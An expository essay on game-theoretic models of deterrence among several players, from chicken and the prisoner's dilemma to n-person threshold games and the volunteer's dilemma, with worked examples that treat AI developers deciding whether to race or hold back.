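# Formal models of deterrence with three or more players, from truels to n-person chicken

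## Threats, games and equilibria: the background

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. For example, a state may threaten to answer an invasion with bombardment, or a supermarket chain may threaten any new competitor with a price war. Quackenbush (2010) writes in *Deterrence theory* that the threat need not be explicit and that the idea is not limited to a particular time or place.

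Most of the theory nevertheless assumes two sides, for historical reasons. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, trace the theory to the years after 1945. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, argued then that atomic weapons had changed the main purpose of armed forces from winning wars to averting them. In the same years, two superpowers replaced the several great powers that had dominated Europe. Strategists such as Thomas Schelling wanted a model of that world and used two-player games.

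People now ask about deterrence in artificial intelligence (AI), where several companies and states are developing advanced systems at once. The threats under discussion are sabotaging a rival's project, imposing sanctions, and racing in return. The examples below therefore use AI developers as players. Each can either hold back, accepting limits on development, or race, developing without those limits.

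### What makes a threat work

In Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, a threat has *capability* if the threatened player would rather leave things alone than act and suffer the consequence. A threat has *credibility* if carrying it out would be rational, meaning that when the moment comes, the threatener would rather do what it threatened than give in. A landlord who threatens to fine a tenant one dollar for a loud party makes a credible threat that lacks capability. If he threatens to burn the building down, the threat has capability but lacks credibility.

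A player is rational here if it picks the option it believes will lead to the outcome it prefers. The preference itself may be foolish, angry or misinformed.

### Two games that differ in one ranking

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, rules about who may do what and when, and a payoff to each player for every way things can turn out. In the tables here 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 its worst, and A's payoff comes first. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

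| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

Mutual racing is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. The definition goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). In that paper, one set of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first set is the best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a set that counters itself. A cell of the table is therefore an equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching while the other's choice stays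 fixed.

Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in how each player ranks its two worst outcomes. The name comes from a contest in which two teenagers drive at each other at high speed and the first to swerve is disgraced. Disgrace is bad, but a collision is worse:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, since either player could hold back and get 2 instead of 1. Mutual restraint is not one either, because each player could race and get 4 instead of 3. The equilibria are the two cells in which one player races and the other holds back. Nash had already pointed out that where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and that this need not be true in other games. In chicken, A prefers one equilibrium and B prefers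 the other, so an observer who knows that the players will reach an equilibrium still cannot tell who will give way.

A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. Zagare and Kilgour work through a case in which they treat the ranks as amounts and A puts the chance that B races at 40 percent. Holding back is then worth 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.6 to A, and racing is worth 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.8, so A races. At 50 percent the two options are worth the same, and above it A does better to hold back. This 50 percent threshold is A's critical risk, a term Daniel Ellsberg used to analyse blackmail.

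The crossover also yields a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A *mixed strategy* means choosing among options with fixed probabilities, as a good player of rock-paper-scissors does. If each developer races with probability one half, both options are worth 2.5 to each of them, so neither can gain by changing. Both race a quarter of the time. Suppose the collision were worth −7 instead of 1. If the other side races with probability *p*, holding back is then worth 3 − *p* and racing is worth 4 − 11*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.1, so both race one time in a hundred. A worse collision makes racing rarer in this equilibrium but never removes it. The calculation can be useful even if nobody randomizes, since the probability can also represent each side's uncertainty about the other.

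Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, but players may not reach one. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) studied rules by which players adjust their choices over time, and proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no rule meeting a minimal set of requirements leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A forecaster therefore needs some reason beyond an equilibrium's existence to expect play to settle there.

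### Threats and the order of moves

Both tables assume that the players choose at the same time. A threat concerns what a player will do after another player moves, so a model of threats needs an order of moves. In the sequential version, A moves first. If A holds back, the game ends and things stay as they were, which suits B. If A races, B can either give in by holding back or race in return.

With the chicken payoffs, suppose B announces that it will race if A does. A then gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so A holds back. B never has to act on the plan, so it loses nothing by having it. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But if A races anyway, B gets 1 for racing and 2 for giving in, so B gives in. A can foresee this, so A races and gets 4.

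The mathematician and economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such empty threats with a refinement called *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which every threat would be rational to carry out if the occasion arose. Analysts find it by solving the last decision first and then working backwards, with each player taking the later choices as given. In the chicken version, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that A races and B gives in.

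With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the result reverses. If A races, B gets 2 by racing in return and only 1 by giving in, so B races. A therefore gets 2 by racing and 3 by holding back, so A holds back when B can respond, even though both players race under the same payoffs when they choose simultaneously.

This reversal has caused confusion in the literature. Fred Lawson, a critic of Zagare's work, objected that applied studies find cooperation more reliable in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, replied that rules are part of a game, so a one-shot table and a sequence of moves with identical payoffs are different games and may end differently. The worked example supports his reply. He also claimed that Lawson's source, Snyder and Diesing's study of international crises, shows the opposite of what Lawson took from it, with deterrence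 likely where preferences resemble the prisoner's dilemma and unlikely where they resemble chicken. That evidence is weaker, because sorting crises this way requires judging what the leaders preferred. Quackenbush, who is on Zagare's side, calls it immensely difficult, if not impossible, to establish whether an action was rational by the actor's own preferences.

### The objection to classical deterrence theory

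Classical deterrence theory is the usual name for the Cold War work of Brodie, Schelling, Herman Kahn and others. They reasoned that nuclear war would be the worst outcome for everyone, and many of them used chicken as their model. They credited the absence of such a war to the threat of retaliation. Zagare and Kilgour object that these two claims are inconsistent. If war is the worst outcome for both players, no rational player would retaliate, so the threat should deter nobody. To explain the peace, a classical theorist has to assume that the same government is rational when it is threatened and irrational when it makes a threat.

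Inconsistent premises also support too many conclusions. Zagare (2023) complains that analysts can draw almost any recommendation from the classical assumptions, citing opposite views on whether Iran or Ukraine should have nuclear weapons.

Classical theorists had two answers. One was commitment. A driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. This works if the wheel is gone, because it removes an option from the game. Governments can seldom remove their options this way, and a promise to act against one's interest can still be broken. The other answer was Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose nuclear war may still choose to raise the risk that one starts by accident, and the political scientist Robert Powell showed that such threats can be part of a subgame-perfect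 equilibrium.

Quackenbush rejects this second answer on historical grounds. The standard example of an accidental war is the First World War, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg found little evidence that events in July 1914 ran out of control. This removes the best-known example, but the rebuttal is weaker than Quackenbush suggests, because a risk can be real, and can frighten people, without ever having produced a war.

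Zagare and Kilgour's own solution is to let preferences vary. Some players would rather fight than give in, which makes their threats credible, as B's was in the prisoner's dilemma version. But Zagare and Kilgour concede in *Perfect Deterrence* that the paradox stands "in a narrow technical sense" when both sides rank conflict last. Anyone who predicts that a threat will work therefore has to argue that the threatener would rather carry it out than yield.

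A bigger threat can deter less than a smaller one. Suppose leaving things alone is worth 3 to A, racing unopposed is worth 4 to A, and giving in is worth 1 to B. Conflict does damage *x* and is worth 4 − *x* to each. The threat hurts A only if *x* is more than 1, and B would carry it out only if *x* is less than 3. Damage of 2 therefore deters A. Damage of 5 would hurt A far more but fails to deter, because A knows that B would rather give in. Zagare favours what strategists call minimum deterrence, a force damaging enough to deter but not so damaging that nobody believes it would be used. The upper limit exists because B suffers along with A. A threat that does its maker little harm, as some kinds of sabotage might, has no such limit.

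The analysis must examine the challenger as well as the defender. Zagare adds a move to the game that lets A back down if B resists A's challenge. The table gives three versions, with A's payoff first and the outcome found by backward reasoning in the last column.

| | A leaves things alone | B gives in | A backs down | Conflict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's threat is credible but does not hurt A enough | 2, 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | Conflict |
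| Neither side's threat is credible | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | A leaves things alone |
| Only A's threat is credible | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | B gives in |

In the middle row, deterrence succeeds even though conflict is the worst outcome for both players. B would resist a challenge because A would then back down to avoid conflict. A foresees this humiliation and does not issue the challenge. The bottom row differs only in that A prefers conflict to humiliation. B would now give in because it expects A to stand firm, so A issues the challenge.

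From such cases Zagare concludes that capability is necessary for deterrence and that credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient. This seems to conflict with *Uncertainty and mutual deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2009), which states that perfect deterrence requires perfect credibility when players are rational and fully informed and cannot make binding agreements. That principle fits the game that ends with B's response, but not the one in the middle row, where A has to move again.

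Zagare reports considerable evidence for the revised theory, though he is judging his own work. The most telling evidence is for its prediction that peace is easier to keep when only one side wants to change things. Senese and Quackenbush studied 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992 and found that imposed settlements, which they expected to leave only one side to deter, lasted longer than negotiated ones. Zagare also cites Johnson, Leeds and Wu, who found that members of more capable and more credible defence pacts are less often the targets of military disputes. A classical theorist would have expected the same, so that finding does little to help choose between the theories.

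### What a third player adds

So far we have considered only A and B. In a duel, each player decides only whether to shoot. When C joins them and each player has one bullet, each must also choose a target. A cannot shoot both B and C, so before provoking A, B has to guess which of the two A would rather shoot.

A third player can also profit while the others fight. In the chicken table, a collision is the worst outcome for everyone. Suppose instead that A and B wreck each other's projects while C stands aside and takes their customers. The payoffs might be 1 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. The conflict that A and B both want to avoid is C's best outcome, so C has no reason to help them avoid it.

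With three players, any two can make a bargain that leaves out the third, which is impossible with two players. Suppose each of the three developers gets 2 when all of them race. A developer that holds back alone gets 1, but if two hold back together, each of them gets 3. Universal racing is a Nash equilibrium because no developer gains by changing alone, yet any two would gain by changing together. Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) excludes such bargains by assuming that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. The earlier *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, instead starts its analysis of games with many players from the coalitions that could form.

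## Choosing the game: who the players are and what each can lose

To predict whether threats will restrain several AI developers, a modeller must first decide who counts as a player, whether the players move at the same time or in turn, whether they meet once or repeatedly, and what each gets in every outcome. Two modellers who choose differently can both reason correctly and reach opposite forecasts. Much of the disagreement about AI races arises this way.

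### Players, moves and repetition

The political scientist Samuel Huntington held that no three-sided arms race had ever happened, and that apparent ones were always sets of two-sided races. Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, rejects this, citing the naval rivalry between Britain, the United States and Japan that the Washington treaty of 1922 ended. He also discusses the United States' withdrawal in 2019 from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The United States blamed Russian violations, but in Zagare's view the real concern was China, which was building up missiles that the treaty stopped the Americans from offsetting. A model with only the United States and Russia as players would leave out that motive.

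With AI, the players might be states or companies. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries and assume that each steers its companies, though they acknowledge overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses two states, because so few states have the computing power and talent to compete. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit.

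The choice of players matters because a firm and a state have different things to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. A government would also lose its population. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took wider losses into account.

The models also differ in timing. In the basic game of Abraham and colleagues, each country chooses once, without knowing what the other has chosen. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm change its speed at any moment after seeing how far its rival has got. Risk arises when the leading firm's technology runs ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. They study two equilibria, one in which both firms race and one in which firms slow down to let safety research catch up. Only the first exists if the risk of disaster is low, only the second if it is high, and both exist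 in between. Because threats depend on the order of moves, a model of this kind suits deterrence better, but the examples below are simpler. The players choose once and at the same time, so that the effect of the payoffs is easy to see.

### The linear game and the threshold game

In the linear game, a developer that holds back loses 1 and creates a benefit *r*, which all *n* developers share equally, including those that race. The loss might be revenue, and the benefit might be a lower risk of accidents. If *m* developers hold back, each racer gets *rm/n* and each developer holding back gets *rm/n* − 1.

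With three developers and *r* = 2, each gets 1 if all hold back and 0 if all race. A developer that races alone gets 4/3 and leaves the other two with 1/3 each. If two race, they get 2/3 each and the one holding back gets −1/3. Zagare uses these numbers for three states deciding whether to arm.

A developer that holds back gives up 1 and gets back *r/n*, so it loses 1 − *r/n*, which is 1/3 here, whatever the others do. Yet if *r* is more than 1, everyone does better when all hold back than when all race, so the game is an n-player prisoner's dilemma. When *r* is larger than *n*, a developer gains by holding back and the dilemma disappears. Zagare points out that the n-player prisoner's dilemma is a class of games, since many sets of payoffs satisfy the definition. These games can differ in how strong the temptation to race is. With *r* still at 2 but ten developers instead of three, each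 one loses 0.8 by holding back.

In the threshold game, racing gains a developer *g*, and everyone loses *L* if more than *k* developers race. With *g* = 1, *L* = 10 and *k* = 1, the world can tolerate one racer but not two:

| Other developers racing | Payoff for holding back | Payoff for racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 0 | −9 |
| Two or more | −10 | −9 |

The middle row is the only one where a developer's choice decides whether the disaster happens, and there it does far better to hold back. In the bottom row the disaster happens whatever the developer does, so it does better to race and collect its 1. In the linear game the better choice doesn't change with the number of racers, because each additional racer does the same damage.

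### How one payoff changes the game

Changing one number turns the three-player linear game into a different game. The table gives a developer's payoff for holding back, which is the same in all three versions, and its payoff for racing in each.

| Others holding back | Hold back | Race: prisoner's dilemma | Race: assurance game | Race: chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 4/3 | **2/3** | 4/3 |
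| One | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| None | −1/3 | 0 | 0 | **−1** |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing adds 1/3 to a developer's payoff whatever the others do. To deter racing, a threat must therefore reduce each racer's payoff by more than 1/3, whether or not the others are racing. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain of the others' restraint still gains by racing.

In the *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, the lone racer gets 2/3 instead of 4/3. A developer now prefers to hold back if both of the others do, and to race otherwise. Everyone holding back and everyone racing are both Nash equilibria, and everyone prefers the first. Holding back gains a developer 1/3 if both others do the same and loses it 1/3 if either does not, so it will hold back only if it thinks the chance that both will do so is better than even. If it treats their choices as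 independent, it has to put each one's chance of holding back above 71 percent. With the same stakes and ten developers, the figure is 93 percent. Threatening any lone racer with a penalty of 2/3 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into this game, but everyone racing would still be an equilibrium.

In the chicken column, universal racing is a disaster worth −1. A developer that expects the other two to race prefers to hold back, and exactly one developer holds back in each pure-strategy equilibrium. The developers can see that universal racing is bad without any threats. As in the two-player version, they dispute who gives way, and threats can make that dispute worse. If two developers convince the third that they will race no matter what, the third holds back and the two racers get 2/3 each.

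### Which game is an AI race?

People who favour racing usually reason that a rival will build the technology anyway, so their own side should build it first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view as a prisoner's dilemma, using a payoff table in which only the order of the numbers matters. The paper disputes that order, arguing that racing raises several risks, that the prize may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race.

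*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-known case for an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. The prospect of that advantage would motivate a race but also make it dangerous. Rivals might attack the project before it finished, or the state might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat the great powers. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overturn its democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would both prefer that neither build superintelligence, and that each would abstain if it believed the other would.

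The last step needs more support than Katzke and Futerman give it. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The two games differ in whether a player prefers mutual restraint to racing *alone*. The dangers they list apply to a lone racer to different degrees. Loss of control would hurt anyone. The rival may or may not carry out a threatened attack. A concentration of power might attract the officials who would control the system.

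In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, which it ranks as equally bad. It therefore builds. If it were sure that China would not, it would hold back, since building would carry a 10 percent risk and holding back none. Katzke and Futerman therefore put their hopes in verification, and argue that it need not be perfect, because the more valuable mutual restraint is, the less confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back. In their illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than 11 percent. The condition is stricter with more players. If a single racer spoils the agreement, a state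 facing two rivals has to put each one's chance of holding back above 33 percent, and a state facing nine rivals above 78 percent.

Abraham and colleagues keep the dilemma in their title. They assume that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work, whether the two countries race or take a slower, lower-risk route. They find that countries are more likely to race when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable, making the game closer to an assurance game than the title suggests. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

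Part of this dispute is about what holding back means. Katzke and Futerman compare racing with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and Abraham and colleagues compare it with a world in which somebody builds AGI more carefully. The model of Roussel and colleagues shows how much this matters. In it, two states either race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause, which is safe but slower. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs each state *C*. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

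*C* ≥ *W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1

where *W* is the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes everything), *s* is the chance that a racer's win is safe (0.85), *B* is the speed gained by racing, and *P* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. *B* equals 1 − *s* divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. With equal rivals, *W* = 1 and that uncertainty at 0.1, *C* has to exceed about 1.6. In this model a state that pauses can still win later. If a mutual pause meant that nobody ever won, *C* would have to exceed 5.7.

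A second formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced, which is about 8.9 in the same case. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 both pause without needing to trust each other. A fourth pattern appears if one state is ahead and has a 90 percent chance of winning an even contest. At *C* = 2 the leader pauses, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues argue that open letters, polls and new safety institutes show that the perceived cost is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their model does not show how closely a government's estimate of *C* follows public opinion. They also expect, without modelling it, that more players would make a moratorium harder to reach.

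### The payoffs that would settle the dispute

To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose a developer gets 1 for winning, −1 for losing to a rival, −10 for a catastrophe, and 0 if nobody races. If both developers race, they are equally likely to win.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back while the other races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, whether one or both race | 0 | 0.45 | −1.45 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
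| 20%, whether one or both race | 0 | −1.2 | −2.8 | −2 | Assurance game |
| 5% if one races, 20% if both do | 0 | 0.45 | −1.45 | −2 | Chicken |

Racing alone stops being worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe passes *w*/(*w* + *c*), where *w* is the value of winning and *c* the loss from catastrophe. Here catastrophe is 10 times as bad as winning is good, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1 percent. For a firm that can lose no more than the business it hopes to gain, it would be 50 percent. The same technology, with the same risks, could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma among companies and an assurance game among governments.

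The value of losing does not appear in that formula, because a developer whose rivals all hold back cannot lose to them. Fear of losing still matters, because it raises the level of trust a developer needs before it will hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the assurance row above, a developer holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to do the same. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, that threshold would rise to 79 percent. The game would still be an assurance game, but trust would be much harder to establish.

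With many developers, the relevant risk is the part that each one adds. Suppose there are ten, and each one that races adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If all ten race, the chance is 10 percent, above the 9 percent at which racing alone stopped being worthwhile. But each developer's own decision to race adds only one point, so racing is the better choice whatever the others do. To identify the game, we therefore need to know how much risk each player adds, not just the total.

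The choice of game therefore depends on whether each developer would still gain by racing if it knew that all the others were holding back. Current behaviour does not show this, since universal racing is an equilibrium of both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. Public statements help little. Fudenberg and Koh note that several heads of American AI firms endorsed slowing down in September 2026, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down together. Better evidence would be what a developer did in secret when it knew that its rivals had stopped, but that situation has hardly arisen.

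Rendall and colleagues argue that China, at least in public, does not obviously act as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence, though it might start if it came to believe the United States was racing. That would fit an assurance game, in which a player's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. It would fit equally well if the Chinese government doubted that superintelligence was near or lacked the chips to compete.

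Differences in how players judge the risk matter too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. In the example above, a single developer that puts the risk at 5 percent will race even if everyone else puts it at 20 percent. Once the others see that it will race, they do better to race too.

### Signs of a badly chosen game

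A forecast is fragile if it reverses when one uncertain payoff moves within its plausible range. For example, in each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose unsafe development get 2 each, and two who both choose safe development get 1 each. Mutual racing is the better joint outcome and nobody wants restraint, a situation game theorists call a *deadlock*. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of a setback that wipes out the player's winnings. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, two safe players do better over the whole race than two unsafe ones, and the deadlock becomes a social dilemma. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model at *C* = 2, equal rivals are in an assurance game if racing carries a 15 percent risk and in an unavoidable race if it carries 5 percent. A forecaster who cannot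 narrow such a range should give each game a probability instead of choosing one.

Picking the game from the topic is also a bad sign. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game scenarios, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. The match holds within the benchmark because each scenario states the payoffs. In one about autonomous weapons, for example, a defence minister learns that accelerating alone brings a decisive edge. But a real company deciding whether to delay a release for safety tests faces both a capability race and a choice about adopting a safe practice, so the topic does not determine which payoffs apply.

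Modellers can also count a threat twice. If the payoff for racing already includes the damage from a rival's attack, as in Katzke and Futerman's list of dangers, adding a threat of sabotage to the model makes racing look worse than it is. It also hides the question of whether the rival would really attack. It is safer to write down first what each player would get if nobody retaliated, and then add retaliation as a move that some player has to choose.

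## How many will hold back: n-person chicken and the volunteer's dilemma

In a game of chicken between two developers, a forecaster has to predict which one gives way, and with ten developers, also how many do. In the threshold game, each developer that races gains *g*, and everyone loses *L* if more than *k* of the *n* developers race. We can use this game to predict fairly precisely how many developers will race, but not which ones. We assume that *L* is larger than *g*, so no developer would cause the disaster for the sake of the gain.

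### Either *k* developers race or all of them do

Suppose there are ten developers, with *g* = 1, *L* = 10 and *k* = 1, and exactly one races. It gets 1 and would get 0 if it stopped. Each of the other nine gets 0 and would get −9 by racing, because a second racer triggers the disaster. So this is a Nash equilibrium, and there are ten such equilibria, one for each possible racer. With *k* = 3 there would be 120, one for each possible set of three racers. Universal restraint is not an equilibrium, because any one developer could then gain 1 by racing without triggering the disaster.

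The danger therefore restrains all but *k* developers, and a greater danger would not restrain any more of them. Raising *L* from 10 to 1,000 would give a second racer more to fear, but it would not deter the first, who can race alone without risking disaster. To stop the first racer, somebody has to threaten a penalty larger than *g* that applies even when there is no risk of disaster.

Now suppose that all ten race and get −9 each. A developer that stops alone leaves nine others racing, so the disaster still happens and it gets −10. No developer gains by stopping alone, so universal racing is an equilibrium too. With only two developers it is not, because either could avert the disaster by stopping and get 0 instead of −9. Universal racing becomes an equilibrium once *n* is at least *k* + 2. Averting the disaster then takes *n* − *k* developers stopping together, nine in this example.

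With *k* = 1, no other number of racers is stable. If two developers race, either would rather stop. If five race, none of them can avert the disaster alone, so the other five might as well join. A forecast that about half of the ten will race therefore needs a factor this game leaves out, such as disagreement among developers about how bad the disaster would be.

Hovi (1986) describes the same pattern in a committee vote in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*. He takes the example from the political scientists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward. A proposal has *s* opponents who are certain to vote against it and a larger group of supporters, each of whom finds attending a nuisance. It passes only if at least *s* + 1 supporters attend. A supporter gains by attending only when exactly *s* others do, since otherwise one more vote changes nothing. In equilibrium, either exactly *s*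 + 1 supporters attend or none do. Attending corresponds to holding back, and staying home to racing.

### When nobody knows who will race

Developers that decide separately have no obvious way to settle which of the ten will be the racer. A mixed equilibrium describes that situation better. Suppose each developer races with probability *p*. Racing adds *g* to its payoff whatever the others do. It also costs the developer *L* if exactly *k* of the others race, because only then does its own choice cause the disaster. The two options are worth the same when

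*g*/*L* = P(exactly *k* of the other *n* − 1 race)

With *k* = 1, the right-hand side is (*n* − 1) × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 2). Set *g*/*L* at 0.1. Two developers then race 10 percent of the time each, and the disaster, which needs both, happens 1 percent of the time. With three or more developers the equation has two solutions:

| Developers | Low solution: each races | Chance of disaster | High solution: each races | Chance of disaster |
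|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.0% | none | none |
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.8% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 35% | 91% |

In the low solution, adding players makes the disaster slightly less likely. Ten developers form 45 pairs, while two form only one, so there are 45 times as many ways for two developers to race at once. But each developer is so much warier of being the second racer that the chance of any given pair both racing falls about 66-fold. A forecaster who multiplies a fixed chance of racing by the number of developers misses the fact that each becomes less likely to race.

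The high solution is useful mainly as a tipping point. If a developer facing nine rivals thinks each is a little more than 35 percent likely to race, the chance that exactly one of them does drops below 10 percent, and racing becomes its better choice. If the others reason the same way, they all end up racing. If the developer thinks each rival is a little less than 35 percent likely to race, it does better to hold back, and the group can drift down to the low solution. The tipping point is 95 percent with three developers, 35 percent with ten and 18 percent with twenty. A larger group is a little safer while its members expect restraint from one another, but a much lower expected chance of racing is enough to tip it into a general race.

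Sometimes there is no mixed solution. For ten developers with *k* = 1, the chance that exactly one of the others races never exceeds 39 percent, whatever *p* is. If the gain from racing exceeds 39 percent of the loss from disaster, a developer that assumes its rivals race independently and with the same probability will always race. A higher threshold makes this more likely. With 100 developers and *k* = 50, the chance that exactly 50 of the other 99 race never exceeds 8 percent, so even a gain of a tenth of the loss makes everyone race. Equilibria with exactly 50 racers still exist, but the developers have to know which 50 will race.

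### Public goods and the value of committing first

Economists call a benefit a public good if nobody can keep others in the group from enjoying it. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups will usually fail to provide such goods, since each member bears the full cost of contributing but receives only a small share of the gain. Many writers since have treated every public good as a prisoner's dilemma. Taylor and Ward objected in 1982 that many are games of chicken. They argued that lakes, fisheries and the atmosphere can absorb exploitation up to a critical level and lose most of their value beyond it. With goods like these, one member's contribution can decide whether the group keeps most of the benefit, and a member in that position gains by contributing.

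Hovi accepts the argument but limits it. He distinguishes goods that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as a lighthouse, from goods that people divide, such as fish. If thousands of boats share a fishery, even a skipper whose restraint would save it may get too small a share of the fish to make holding back worthwhile. Safety from an AI catastrophe is like the lighthouse, because protecting a tenth company leaves no less protection for the other nine.

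Committing first is an advantage here, as it is between two drivers. In the ten-developer example, a developer that visibly and irrevocably commits to racing gets 1, and the other nine do best to hold back and get 0. But if two commit before either sees the other's move, disaster is certain, and the remaining eight might as well race too. The first commitment should discourage others when *k* = 1, because it fills the only place, but when *k* = 3 it leaves two places and gives the rest reason to hurry.

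A player can also commit to giving way only if others do. Hovi's example is the oil market of 1986, when Saudi Arabia and Kuwait announced that they would not restrict output unless other exporters did. If other exporters believed this, a smaller producer such as Norway could no longer assume that the price would stay up if it did not restrict its own output. Its choice would decide the outcome, and the game would change from chicken or the prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.

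In theory, the same device can deter even the first racer in the threshold game. Suppose developer A moves first and the nine others announce that they will all race if A does. Once A has raced, each of the nine expects the other eight to race too and cannot avert the disaster alone, so it does better by racing. The threat is therefore part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which A holds back. But once A has raced, the nine also have another equilibrium, in which they all hold back, A races alone and nobody suffers. They would much prefer this outcome, and A can guess that, so the threat may not deter A.

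### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Each of *n* people gets a benefit *U* if at least one of them acts, and everyone who acts bears a smaller cost *K*. Hovi illustrates it with several people on a dock watching someone drown. One rescuer is enough, but each would rather someone else did it. The dilemma is the threshold game with *k* = *n* − 1, because the disaster happens only if nobody acts. Since *n* is only *k* + 1, there is no trap of universal racing, and in each pure equilibrium exactly one person acts.

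To find the mixed equilibrium, let each person fail to act with probability *q*. Someone who acts gets *U* − *K* for certain. Someone who does not gets *U* unless all *N* − 1 others fail to act as well, which is worth *U* × (1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)). The two are equal when *q*^(*N* − 1) = *K*/*U*, so *q* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N* − 1)). The chance that nobody acts is *q* multiplied by itself *N* times:

P(nobody acts) = (*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

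If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, the formula gives:

| People | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards 20 percent, which is *K*/*U*. This is because the indifference condition fixes the chance that none of the *others* acts at 20 percent in a group of any size. For nobody to act, the remaining person must abstain too, and the chance of that rises towards 100 percent as the group grows.

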